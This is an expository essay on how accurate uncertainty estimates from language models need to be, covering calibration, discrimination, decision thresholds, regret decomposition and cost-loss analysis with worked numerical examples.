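# How accurate must an imperfect uncertainty quantification method be to be useful?

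## What these methods measure and what it means for them to be accurate

An uncertainty quantification method indicates how uncertain a system's output is. The indication may be a number, as in a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, or a set of candidate answers. There is already a large literature on such methods for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 papers. These models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so a good warning signal would let a system withhold a doubtful answer, ask the user what they meant, or pass the question to a person. But the methods also err, sometimes badly, and how much that matters depends first on what their numbers mean.

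### Three ways to score one answer

Suppose someone asks a language model who directed *Fight Club*, and the model correctly answers David Fincher. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses this question to illustrate three families of methods. All three produce a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 attached to one answer.

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence. If it is asked how confident it is that Fincher directed the film and writes "75%", the score is 0.75. This score is the model's reported confidence, which many papers call "verbal confidence". The wording of the request varies a good deal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten labelled classes, from "No chance" for 0 to 0.1 up to "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1, and instructs it to choose one without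 reasoning or explanation.

Sampled agreement scores an answer by how often the model gives it when asked the same question repeatedly, and ignores what the model writes about itself. The answers can differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, with some tokens more likely than others. If the model answers Fincher in 95 of 100 tries, Fincher's score is 0.95. If it answers Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, Fincher's score is 0.40. "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher" have to count as one answer, so the method needs a way to tell which answers mean the same thing. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, draw 16 answers per question and use a language model to group them by meaning. Each score therefore requires the computing of 16 answers.

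The output probability method scores a statement by the probability the model gives to the token "True" after a prompt such as "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" The model always gives some probability to irrelevant tokens, so Matta and colleagues divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" has 0.20, the score is 0.75. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which the providers of many commercial models withhold.

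These methods can give different scores to the same answer. When Matta and colleagues tested all three on one model with 1,500 short factual questions, reported confidence and output probability clustered at the extremes of the scale, while sampled agreement was spread across the full range. A score of 0.9 therefore means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

### The chance of being right and the model's own confidence

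A score of 0.75 for Fincher could mean that answers like this are right three times in four, or that the model is three-quarters sure. The second reading is about the model's credence, its degree of confidence in a proposition, if it has such a thing (Keeling and Street think the evidence is inconclusive). Researchers often conflate the two. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defines confidence as "a model's estimate that its answer is correct", which has elements of both.

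Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment, quality is the match between forecasts and what then happened, and value is the benefit to people who make decisions with the forecast. Brooks and Doswell (1996) used his scheme when comparing forecasts with observations, and noted that they could not assess consistency. An archive of forecasts and outcomes doesn't record what the forecaster privately thought.

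Language model research is in much the same position. Uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, as Liang and colleagues point out, so researchers have to judge a score against something they can check. In 146 of the 159 papers, they judge it against correctness. Only six papers compare two of a model's own signals, such as its reported confidence and the agreement among its sampled answers. This is about as close as the literature comes to checking a score against credence, but it is not very close, because two signals can agree and both be inaccurate.

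A method can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at the other. For example, a model trained on text that repeats a false film credit might name the wrong director in 100 tries out of 100. The resulting score of 1.0 may well reflect the model's state perfectly, but it is badly misleading about who directed the film. Conversely, Keeling and Street quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could produce well-calibrated probabilities just by imitating a person who is good at judging their own reliability. Those probabilities would suit a user who wants to know how often the answers are right, but would reveal nothing about the model's own confidence. Keeling and Street grant that this may be all anyone needs for practical purposes. It falls short for researchers who want models to be honest about their internal states.

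There is experimental evidence that a method can track one of these targets better than the other. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and reported their confidence. In a later step they had not been told to expect, they chose whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, reported confidence predicted that choice clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Output probability mostly predicted the two about equally well. Willingness to stand by an answer is not quite the same as credence, but it is a fact about the model, and reported confidence seems to track it more closely than it tracks correctness.

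### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

Even when the target is correctness, "accurate" has several meanings. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the usual measures into calibration, ranking and coverage.

Calibration is the property that, among answers given confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. Say a method gives 0.9 to 100 answers and 0.6 to another 100. It is calibrated if 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right. If only 75 of the first group are right, there is a gap of 0.15 there and none in the second group. Calibration error summarises such gaps. The commonest version is their average, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

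$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group *b* and $N$ is the total, and the example gives 0.075. Matta and colleagues square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight and produces 0.106 for the same data. Real scores rarely take only two values, so researchers sort them into bins (Matta and colleagues use twenty), and a bin with few answers gives an unreliable estimate.

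Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Halving every score keeps the order and therefore the AUROC the same, even though 0.45 means something quite different from 0.9 as a probability.

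Of the 146 correctness papers in Liang and colleagues' survey, 81 report only ranking measures. A developer can use such results to decide which answers to check first, but not to determine whether answers scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

AUROC figures for the same family of methods vary with details that the family's name doesn't specify. Kumaran found 0.62 to 0.80 for output probability and 0.51 to 0.68 for reported confidence, across four models and two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Matta and colleagues tested one model and got 0.825 for sampled agreement, but only 0.596 for output probability and 0.559 for reported confidence. Kumaran computed output probability from the letters of a multiple-choice question, while Matta and colleagues computed it from the word "True" after an answer the model had written freely. The models and questions also differed, so the two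 results don't really contradict each other.

For methods that produce a set of candidate answers, coverage is how often the set contains the true one. If a method gives a short list of directors for each of 100 films, and the right name is on the list 91 times, coverage is 91%. Listing every director who ever lived would give 100% coverage, so coverage is only informative alongside the average set size. A method that reaches 91% with an average of two names per film is far more useful than one that averages twelve.

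A method can have zero calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a method assigns 0.7 to every answer. Exactly 70% of those answers are right, so calibration error is zero. But AUROC is 0.5, the value for guessing, because every right answer ties with every wrong one. Matta and colleagues give this example in general form. In their own measurements, the lowest calibration error of the three families was 0.251, for sampled agreement, so ranking by calibration error alone would put the constant above all of them. The constant could help someone decide whether to use the model at all, but it carries no information about whether a particular answer, such as Fincher, is right.

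Some real systems give nearly constant confidence scores. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. This is worse than the textbook constant score, which at least equals the model's accuracy. The same models' token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better, so the models contain information about correctness that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

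### Typical of what?

All of these measures are averages over a collection of cases, and what counts as a typical case depends on the collection. For example, suppose a method gives a score of 0.8 to 1,000 answers about films. Of these, 900 concern well-known films and 765 are right, while 100 concern obscure films and 35 are right. In total, 800 of the 1,000 answers are right, so the score is exactly calibrated on the whole collection, even though the true rate is 85% for well-known films and 35% for obscure ones. If a film archive uses the same method, four in five of its questions concern obscure films, and the model does as well on each kind as before, only 45% of the answers scored 0.8 will be right.

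Typical cases are the common ones in a stated population of uses, and unusual cases are the rare ones. Neither term has a meaning unless the population is stated. Machine learning research often uses the training data as the reference. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, call an input atypical when the training data represent it poorly. They stress that such an input can belong to a group that is present in the training data but rare. They sorted test inputs by this measure for several image and text classifiers and one small language model. As the inputs became rarer, calibration error rose and accuracy fell, and at the same level of confidence the rarer inputs got more overconfident predictions. The models are old now, but the pattern is still worrying. However, rarity in the training data is different from rarity in use, as the archive shows.

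An overall check cannot find miscalibration within subgroups, because it treats all answers with the same score alike. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes a stricter requirement, that scores be calibrated within every subgroup in a collection. The errors this catches depend on which subgroups the collection includes. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a subgroup, as *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) illustrates, and only dividing that subgroup further reveals the errors.

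In dividing questions into groups, Matta and colleagues take the extreme case of those the model answered wrongly, where any score above zero is too high. It seems unfair to hold this against a method, because nobody can pick out these questions without already knowing the answers. The groups worth checking are ones a user could recognise beforehand, such as questions on one topic or in one language.

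### The question in ordinary words

Should someone act on a method's uncertainty estimates if they are usually roughly right but occasionally far off?

How accurate a method must be depends partly on its use, which Murphy discussed under value. An editor with time to recheck a tenth of a model's film credits needs good discrimination but can tolerate poor calibration, because only the order of the scores decides which credits to recheck. Someone betting on the same credits needs the probabilities themselves to be right. The consequences of a mistake also matter, since a mistake that loses a point in a pub quiz may lead to a lawsuit if it appears in a contract. Users also need evidence that the method meets their requirements on the population where they will apply it, including the rare cases, even though an ordinary test sample contains only a few of them.

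## How much error a decision can tolerate

A person using a model's answer can usually accept it or check it first. Let a check cost 1, in minutes or dollars or any other unit, and assume it always finds the right answer. Let a wrong answer that slips through cost 10. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, accepting it costs 10(1 − *p*) on average, so accepting is the cheaper choice when

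$$10(1-p) < 1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 0.9$$

The value 0.9 is the decision threshold, the confidence at which the best action changes. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The threshold falls to 0.5 if a wrong answer costs 2 and rises to 0.99 if a wrong answer costs 100.

Suppose a user accepts an answer without checking it because a method gave it a score of 0.95. If answers like this one are right 92% of the time, accepting costs 0.8 on average, which is still less than the 1 that a check costs. Accepting was therefore the right decision, and the error in the score did no harm. If such answers are right only 80% of the time, accepting costs 2 on average, and the user loses 1 per case by not checking.

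Underconfidence is also wasteful. A user who sees 0.85 will spend 1 on checking an answer, but if such answers are right 98% of the time, accepting it would have cost only 0.2 on average. Underconfidence can waste at most the 1 spent on the check, while overconfidence can waste up to 9. At these costs, a method that tends towards underconfidence is safer.

### A bound on the loss

The same reasoning works for any number of actions, as long as there are two possible outcomes. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, prove a general version while studying when software agents can reuse decisions they have already worked out. Each action's expected cost is a straight line in the probability. The slope of the line is what the user has at stake in that action, meaning how much more it costs under one outcome than under the other. Accepting an answer has a slope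 of 10 in the example, and checking has a slope of 0. If a user acts on an estimate $\hat{p}$ when the true probability is $p$, then

$$\text{loss} \le |\hat{p} - p| \times \text{(largest difference in slope between two actions)}$$

and the loss is zero unless a decision threshold lies between $\hat{p}$ and $p$.

The bound holds because the chosen action has the lowest expected cost at $\hat{p}$. Each action's expected cost is a straight line in the probability, so moving from $\hat{p}$ to $p$ can't change the difference in cost between two actions by more than the distance moved times the difference in their slopes. Another action can therefore be better at $p$ by at most that amount. For a score of 0.95 and a true rate of 0.80, the bound is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. The actual loss is only 1, because the part of the error between 0.95 and the threshold did no harm.

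Vatsa and Eiers illustrate this with software testing at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. When an automated test fails, either the latest code change broke something (a regression) or the test is one that sometimes fails even when the change is harmless (an intermittent failure). Marking a real regression as intermittent wastes two hours of developers' time, and backing out (undoing) a harmless change wastes one. Escalating the failure to a person takes a quarter of an hour in either case. If *b* is the probability of a regression, the expected hours lost are 2*b* for marking the failure intermittent, 1 − *b* for backing out the change, and 0.25 for escalating. Marking the failure intermittent therefore loses the least time when *b* is below 0.125, backing out the change when *b* is above 0.75, and escalating in between.

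An estimate of 0.3 when the truth is 0.5 therefore wastes no time, because escalating is the right choice at either value. An estimate of 0.8 when the truth is 0.7 is only half as far off, but it leads to a backout, which loses an expected 0.3 hours. Escalating would have lost 0.25 hours, which is three minutes less.

Vatsa and Eiers found something like this in their data. Among the 198 failures they used for validation, their system was most confident about 71 that it labeled regressions. Of these, 51 (72%) were real regressions, just short of the 75% at which backing out pays. After they recalibrated the system, its average cost on a separate set of failures with real outcomes fell from $16.18 to $14.16.

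Rough probabilities can also be good enough. Vatsa and Eiers asked a language model to estimate the probabilities in a simulated coding task where they knew the true values, then computed the best moves from its estimates. Tasks took 29.9 minutes on average, the same as with the true probabilities. When the model chose each move itself, the average was 32.2 to 33.0 minutes. Any errors in the estimates therefore added no time on average, but the model's poor choices of moves added two to three minutes.

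### Miscalibration and missing information

So far we have assumed that all answers with the same score are equally likely to be right. In practice their chances of being right differ, and this creates a loss that better calibration can't remove.

Suppose the answers that score 0.95 are right only 80% of the time. Half concern well-known topics, where the model is right 98% of the time, and half concern obscure ones, where it is right 62% of the time. A user who trusts the score accepts every answer and loses an average of 2 per answer. A user who knows from past cases that 0.95 means 80% checks every answer and loses 1 per answer. A user who could also see which kind of topic each answer concerned would accept the well-known half, with an average loss of 0.2, and check the obscure half, with a loss of 1, for an overall average of 0.6. The trusting user therefore loses 1.4 more per answer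 than this third user, 1.0 from miscalibration and 0.4 from missing information.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that the loss always splits in this way. They call the two parts calibration regret and grouping regret:

$$\underbrace{2.0 - 0.6}_{\text{total regret}} = \underbrace{(2.0 - 1.0)}_{\text{calibration regret}} + \underbrace{(1.0 - 0.6)}_{\text{grouping regret}}$$

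Calibration regret is zero if the user would act the same way knowing the true rate for that score. Otherwise, it equals the difference in stakes times the distance from the true rate to the threshold, which here is 10 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 1.

Grouping regret is harder to determine because it depends on how the individual probabilities fall on either side of the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on it from the variance of those probabilities. In the example, the variance is 0.0324, which gives bounds of 0 and 0.53, and the actual grouping regret is 0.4. Variance matters most when the true rate for a score is close to the threshold, because even a small amount then puts some cases on the wrong side of the threshold.

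Recalibration means replacing each score with the accuracy observed among past answers that had that score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibrating and then applying the original threshold is the best possible use of the score alone. If a higher score never means lower accuracy, moving the threshold works equally well. For example, if a method always reports half the correct probability, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.45 gives the same decisions as the correct probabilities would. Both remedies require labelled cases, and neither helps with the missing 0.4, because the 98% answers and the 62% answers still share a score. Separating them requires more information, such as the topic of the question, or further training of the model.

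The two parts can be estimated from data, at least for simple classifiers. Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied six hate speech detection models to 14 datasets and varied the costs to get 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. They compared their estimate of calibration regret with the benefit obtained from isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that fits a rising curve to past outcomes. The estimate accounted for 88% of the variation in benefit, while four versions of calibration error predicted the benefit very poorly. Some of this difference is inevitable, because the benefit changes with the threshold and calibration error is a single number for each model and dataset. The same limitation makes calibration error a poor guide to decisions.

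When they retrained the last layer of each model, which can reduce both kinds of regret, the sum of the two regret estimates accounted for 83% of the variation in how much retraining helped. Calibration errors and other standard measures accounted for at most 20%. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. So once a developer has applied isotonic regression, most further gains will probably come from information that the score lacks.

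### A miscalibrated score can be the better one

Missing information also costs money, so a well-calibrated score can be worse than a miscalibrated one. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives an example with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always forecasts a 50% chance of rain, which is perfectly calibrated. The other forecasts 100% before 99% of wet days and 0% before 99% of dry days, and these forecasts are never wrong. On the remaining 1% of days it forecasts 49% or 51%. These forecasts are slightly miscalibrated, because it rains on 51% of the days when it forecasts 49% and on 49% of the days when it forecasts 51%.

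*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of calibration research by Gopalan and Hu (2025), assigns a loss of 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 to getting caught in the rain without one. With these losses, carrying an umbrella is worthwhile when the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who relies on the constant forecast carries one every day and has an average daily loss of 0.05. Someone who relies on the miscalibrated forecast carries one needlessly on only half of the uncertain days and has an average daily loss of 0.0005, a hundredth as much. Feng and colleagues report that the miscalibrated forecast is never worse than the constant one, for any decision and any losses.

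The example is extreme, and its miscalibration is confined to a few forecasts in the middle of the range. A method that is confidently wrong near a user's threshold can do worse than a constant forecast. But the example does show that calibration alone is not enough to choose between two methods.

### What calibration error bounds

Perfect calibration guarantees that users who have only the score can do no better than take it at face value, however they weigh different errors. Gopalan and Hu make this point for yes-or-no outcomes, and Simeone (2026) extends it to more general outcomes in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. Calibration is therefore convenient when a developer doesn't know what users will do with the scores, because each user can apply their own threshold without first collecting data to correct the scores.

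Calibration error gives a weaker version of the same guarantee. If we average the bound from Vatsa and Eiers over all cases, a user's average loss from miscalibration is at most the calibration error times the difference in stakes. This holds when calibration error is computed separately for every distinct score, because sorting scores into bins can hide some of the error. In the previous section's example, 75 of 100 answers scored 0.9 were right, as were 60 of 100 scored 0.6, so the calibration error was 0.075. With a difference in stakes of 10, the average loss from miscalibration is at most 0.75 per answer.

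But the actual loss may be anywhere below that ceiling. A user who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.9 checks all 200 of these overconfident answers and loses nothing from the miscalibration. If the loss from a wrong answer is 9.9 instead of 10, the threshold drops just below 0.9, the user accepts all 200, and the loss from miscalibration jumps to about 0.74 per answer, even though the calibration error is the same.

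Feng and colleagues describe two measures for decisions whose stakes are unknown but limited. Both take the worst case over all such decisions. U-calibration, from Robert Kleinberg and colleagues, compares a user who takes the forecasts at face value with one who acts on the best single fixed forecast. Calibration decision loss, from Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu, compares the first user with one who knows the true frequency behind each forecast.

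U-calibration error and calibration decision loss can differ sharply. Suppose a forecaster knows the weather perfectly but publishes 50.001% before every wet day and 49.999% before every dry day. The umbrella owner who takes these forecasts at face value carries an umbrella every day and loses 0.05, the same as with a constant forecast of 50%. No other user does worse than with the constant forecast either, so the U-calibration error is zero. But someone who knew that 50.001% meant rain and 49.999% meant no rain would lose nothing, so calibration decision loss is high, and the ordinary calibration error is almost 0.5. U-calibration error is therefore the better measure for a user worried about being misled, and calibration decision loss is better for a developer deciding whether to recalibrate.

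None of these measures covers missing information. The constant forecast of 50% scores perfectly on all three.

Methods that produce a set of candidate answers suit a different kind of user, one who wants to be fairly sure of avoiding a bad result and doesn't mind a slightly worse average result. Simeone shows that such a user can pick the action with the best worst case within the set. If the set contains the truth 90% of the time, the result will be at least that good at least 90% of the time. An organiser who has a 90% set of 80 to 110 guests, for example, can order 110 chairs. If the set covers only 80% of cases, the organiser can count on having enough chairs only 80% of the time. There is no threshold here to absorb small errors, although some misses are harmless, such as when only 70 guests turn up.

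### Do the usual metrics pick the most useful method?

Researchers often compare uncertainty methods without a particular decision in mind, so they rank the methods by general metrics. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) ask what losses a user would need to face for such a ranking to be right. They call a metric decision-aligned if it always ranks methods by their average usefulness under some weighting of possible losses.

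For yes-or-no decisions, the relevant quantity is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. In the checking example, a needless check loses 1. A missed error loses 10, but catching it would have required a check, so the net loss from a miss is 9. The ratio is therefore 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

Accuracy is decision-aligned only for users whose share is exactly 0.5. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0), gives equal weight to every share from 0 to 1. The log score, which penalises a method by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, gives more weight to shares the closer they are to 0 or 1, where one of the two mistakes does almost no harm compared with the other and the user barely needs a probability. Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings pathological. That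 seems harsh on the Brier score, since equal weights are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the users, though they are a poor choice for someone who knows that misses usually do much more harm than false alarms.

No weighting of costs reproduces how calibration error, or AUROC for detecting errors, ranks methods. When a user accepts or checks answers one at a time, each answer adds its own cost, whatever scores the other answers got. But in calibration error, an overconfident answer can cancel out an underconfident one in the same bin, so changing one score may improve or worsen the total depending on the other scores in that bin. Ranking measures such as AUROC have a similar problem. When the task is to pick a fixed number of cases, such as the most promising 1%, none of the usual metrics is aligned with the decision, because they all count cases that the user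 never picks.

These proofs show that a metric can rank two methods wrongly, but not how often it will. Schneider and colleagues therefore ran experiments that included their own metrics, which average the user's cost under an explicit weighting. For yes-or-no decisions, their weighting peaks at a share of 0.1, and 90% of the weight falls where a miss costs between 1.7 and 29 times as much as a false alarm. In tests with ten models on standard datasets, their metrics agreed best with usefulness, which isn't surprising because the researchers drew the test costs from the same weightings that define the metrics.

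A case study on electricity trading is more informative. A wind farm operator offers power for sale a day ahead and may face a penalty if the farm produces more or less than promised, so not bidding can be better when the forecast is very uncertain. Schneider and colleagues trained forecasting models on data from a Belgian wind farm for June to November 2024 and calculated what each would have earned in December. They then used Kendall's tau to compare the models' ranking by profit with their ranking under each metric. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The ranges come from resampling the days of December 100 times.

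| Metric used to rank the models | Median agreement with profit | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Log score | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| AUROC for detecting errors | 0.07 | −0.38 to 0.56 |
| Squared error of the forecast | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| First metric from Schneider and colleagues | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second metric from Schneider and colleagues | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

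A value of −0.24 means that, in about 62% of pairs, the model with the lower calibration error earned less. Schneider and colleagues describe their own metrics as the only ones with stable positive agreement, but every range in the table includes zero, including the ranges for their metrics. Data from one wind farm over one month can't establish which metric is best. They do give some reason to doubt that lower calibration error means better decisions, and the theory gives further reason to doubt it.

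### Comparing a score with a fixed policy

A user who ignores the scores can still accept every answer or check every answer. A score is worth using only if using it leads to better results than both of these policies, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do the user and how much effort checking takes.

Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to study how much forecast error a decision can tolerate. A user can pay a cost *C* for protection, and an unprotected user loses *L* if bad weather comes. The user should pay when the probability of bad weather exceeds *C*/*L*. The analyst varies *L* to find out which users benefit from the forecast. The model also applies to checking an answer, where checking is the protection and a wrong answer is the bad weather.

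For example, 1,000 answers might each get one of three scores. Of the 500 scored 0.95, 92% are right, as are 70% of the 300 scored 0.7 and 40% of the 200 scored 0.4. Only the top group is miscalibrated, and the calibration error is just 0.015. In total, 250 answers are wrong. Checking an answer costs 1.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Total cost using the score | Accept everything | Check everything | Saving over the better fixed policy |
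|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 460 | 500 | 1,000 | 40 |
| 4 | 660 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 340 |
| 10 | 900 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 15 | 1,100 | 3,750 | 1,000 | −100 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 6,250 | 1,000 | 0 |

The score beats both fixed policies when a wrong answer costs between about 1.7 and 12.5 times as much as a check. Below 1.7 the user accepts every answer with or without the score, and above 20 the user checks every answer either way. Between 12.5 and 20, the user is worse off with the score than without it. The threshold for accepting an answer is then between 0.92 and 0.95, so the user accepts the overconfident group, which is scored 0.95 but is correct only 92% of the time. At just under 20, the total cost is about 1,300, which is 30% more than checking everything. A calibration error of 0.015 is therefore harmless to most of these users but too large for a few. Relabelling 0.95 as 0.92 would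 remove the harm.

Meteorologists usually express the saving as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. With a perfect forecast, a user would check only the 250 wrong answers, at a cost of 250. When a wrong answer costs 4, the score saves 340 of a possible 750, or 45%. When it costs 10, the share is 13%. The saving peaks at a cost of 4 because the two fixed policies are equally good there.

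Medicine has a close relative of this method. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge whether a prediction model would help doctors decide whom to treat or test. It starts from the probability of disease at which a doctor would act, $p_t$. A doctor who orders a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer is in effect willing to do nine needless biopsies to find one cancer. The method uses that exchange rate to combine the two results into a single figure:

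$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The analyst plots net benefit over the range of $p_t$ that reasonable doctors might hold, next to the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. In the example with 1,000 answers, a wrong answer that costs 10 corresponds to a $p_t$ of 0.1. Using the score means checking 500 answers, of which 210 are wrong and 290 are right, for a net benefit of 0.178. Checking everything gives 0.167 and checking nothing gives 0. The score's advantage of 0.011 over checking everything is equivalent to catching about 11 more wrong answers per 1,000 with no more needless checks. Catching each wrong answer saves 9, which gives the same total saving of 100 as in the table.

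A curve also shows the costs at which a score isn't useful, which an average over costs hides. The score in the example would do well on most averages, probably including those that Schneider and colleagues recommend, but a user for whom a wrong answer costs 15 should still not rely on it. Both methods assume that every mistake costs the same, which is hard to defend when a few failures are far worse than the rest.

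In the Mozilla study, the recalibrated system did not measurably outperform a simple fixed rule. The system cost $14.16 per failure, while rerunning the failed test once and then escalating cost $13.23, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study included only 169 failures, all of which Mozilla had already chosen to rerun at least twice, so they may not be representative. The system still clearly benefited from using probabilities, since a version that treated the likeliest explanation as certain cost $32.79 per failure.

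## Whether accuracy in typical cases can outweigh failure in unusual ones

Suppose a method gives sensible scores in typical cases and badly misleading ones in a few unusual cases. The argument for using it anyway is that the user has no perfect method to choose instead. The real alternative is whatever the user would otherwise do, such as checking every answer, and that costs something too. Say that using the method gains *g* per typical case compared with the best alternative and loses *h* per unusual case, and that a share *e* of cases is unusual. The method is then better on average when

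$$(1-e)\,g > e\,h, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad e < \frac{g}{g+h}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even share of unusual cases. In the earlier example, where a check costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 10, *g* is 1, the saving from skipping a check, and *h* is 9, the net loss from a missed error. The method is beneficial overall if fewer than 10% of cases are unusual. If a wrong answer costs 100, *h* is 99 and the limit is 1%. Each limit is one minus the decision threshold for the same costs, which was 0.9 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

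This argument is strong because it requires no accuracy in the unusual cases, since *h* is set on the assumption that the method fails there. It also doesn't depend on why the method works or whether its scores reflect the model's own confidence. Rejecting the method also forgoes a large benefit. If 2% of 1,000 cases are unusual and *h* is 9, the method saves 980 in the typical cases and loses 180 in the 20 unusual ones, so a user who rejects it because of those 20 failures gives up a net benefit of 800.

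Two details weaken the argument. First, typical cases include some ordinary mistakes, which reduce *g*. If 2% of the typical answers a user accepts are wrong, *g* falls from 1 to 0.8 and the break-even share falls from 10% to about 8%. Second, *e* is the share of unusual cases among those where the user acts on the score, and this share can be much higher than the share of unusual cases overall.

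### A stricter threshold can raise the error rate

In selective answering, a system gives only the answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold and withholds or checks the rest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are unusual, and all 20 are wrong but have confidence above 0.99, perhaps because the model's training text repeats the same mistakes. At a threshold of 0.95, these 20 pass along with 490 typical answers, about 10 of which are wrong. The user then accepts 510 answers, of which about 30 (5.9%) are wrong.

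A user who finds this error rate too high might raise the threshold to 0.99. Now only 200 typical answers pass, 1 of them wrong, but the 20 unusual ones, all wrong, still pass. The user accepts 220 answers, and 21 of them (9.5%) are wrong.

| Threshold | Typical answers accepted | Wrong typical answers | Wrong unusual answers | Error rate | Saving over checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
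| 0.95 | 490 | 10 | 20 | 5.9% | 210 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 1 | 20 | 9.5% | 10 |

The score works as it should on typical answers, where the stricter threshold lowers the error rate from 2% to 0.5%. But the threshold removes only typical answers, so the unusual ones rise from 3.9% to 9.1% of accepted answers. Most of the saving disappears in the last column, which uses the costs of 1 and 10.

If each wrong answer costs 100, the decision threshold is 0.99, so the user has good reason to choose it. Without the unusual answers, using it would save 100 compared with checking everything, but including them turns that saving into a loss of 1,880.

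The result depends on the unusual answers having the highest scores. If their scores were spread out like those of other wrong answers, a stricter threshold would remove most of them. Tests designed to make language models' scores fail are needed to determine whether they fail in the more harmful way, by giving unusual wrong answers the highest scores.

### Objections to the argument

The stakes may be highest in the cases where the method fails. A question about a rare drug interaction is likely to be less familiar to a model than one about aspirin, and a wrong answer may do more harm. Because *h* is the average loss in unusual cases, it can account for these higher stakes, which lower the share of unusual cases at which the method breaks even. But this requires an upper limit on *h*. Suppose 2% of cases are unusual and each causes a loss of 9, but one in a thousand of these causes a further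 loss of 50,000. That raises *h* to 59 and turns an average gain of 0.80 per case into a loss of 0.20. These extreme losses occur about once in 50,000 cases, so a user could easily see 10,000 cases without one and conclude that the method is worth using.

The average already includes failures that come without warning, and the alternatives can also fail this way, as when a tired proofreader misses an error. Even so, a warning would help a lot. Suppose the user in the selection example checks every question on a list of risky topics. If those checks cover 16 of the 20 unusual answers and 49 of the 490 typical ones, the saving at a threshold of 0.95 rises from 210 to about 315. The lack of warning also makes *e* harder to measure, because people can't count failures they don't notice.

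The share of unusual cases may also change after the user has measured it, because people start asking different questions or a provider alters the model or its settings. Keeling and Street point out that sampled agreement depends partly on how the software picks tokens. The temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the likelier tokens. The top-p setting restricts the choice to the likeliest few, and a value close to zero all but guarantees the same answer every time. A company that lowered either setting to make its chatbot more predictable would push scores towards 1 for wrong answers as well as right ones, although the model itself would not have changed.

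The usual reply is to keep measuring the share and to leave a margin. If *h* is 9 times *g*, a share of 2% can grow fivefold before the method stops being useful, but if *h* is 99 times *g*, a share of 0.5% can only double. No margin is safe, however, when someone profits from the failures. A seller who finds a false claim that a shopping assistant accepts with confidence 0.99 can repeat it wherever it brings in money. Past cases then don't predict the share well, because it depends on the seller's choices. Limiting the harm each failure can do, or how often anyone can trigger one, gives better protection.

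Finally, a method that produces a gain on average may be unfair to the people who bear its failures. Suppose one group asks 5% of all questions, 40% of its questions are unusual, and nobody else asks any unusual ones. Unusual questions still make up 2% of the total, and the average gain is still 0.80 per case. But the group loses an average of 3 per case, while everyone else gains 1.
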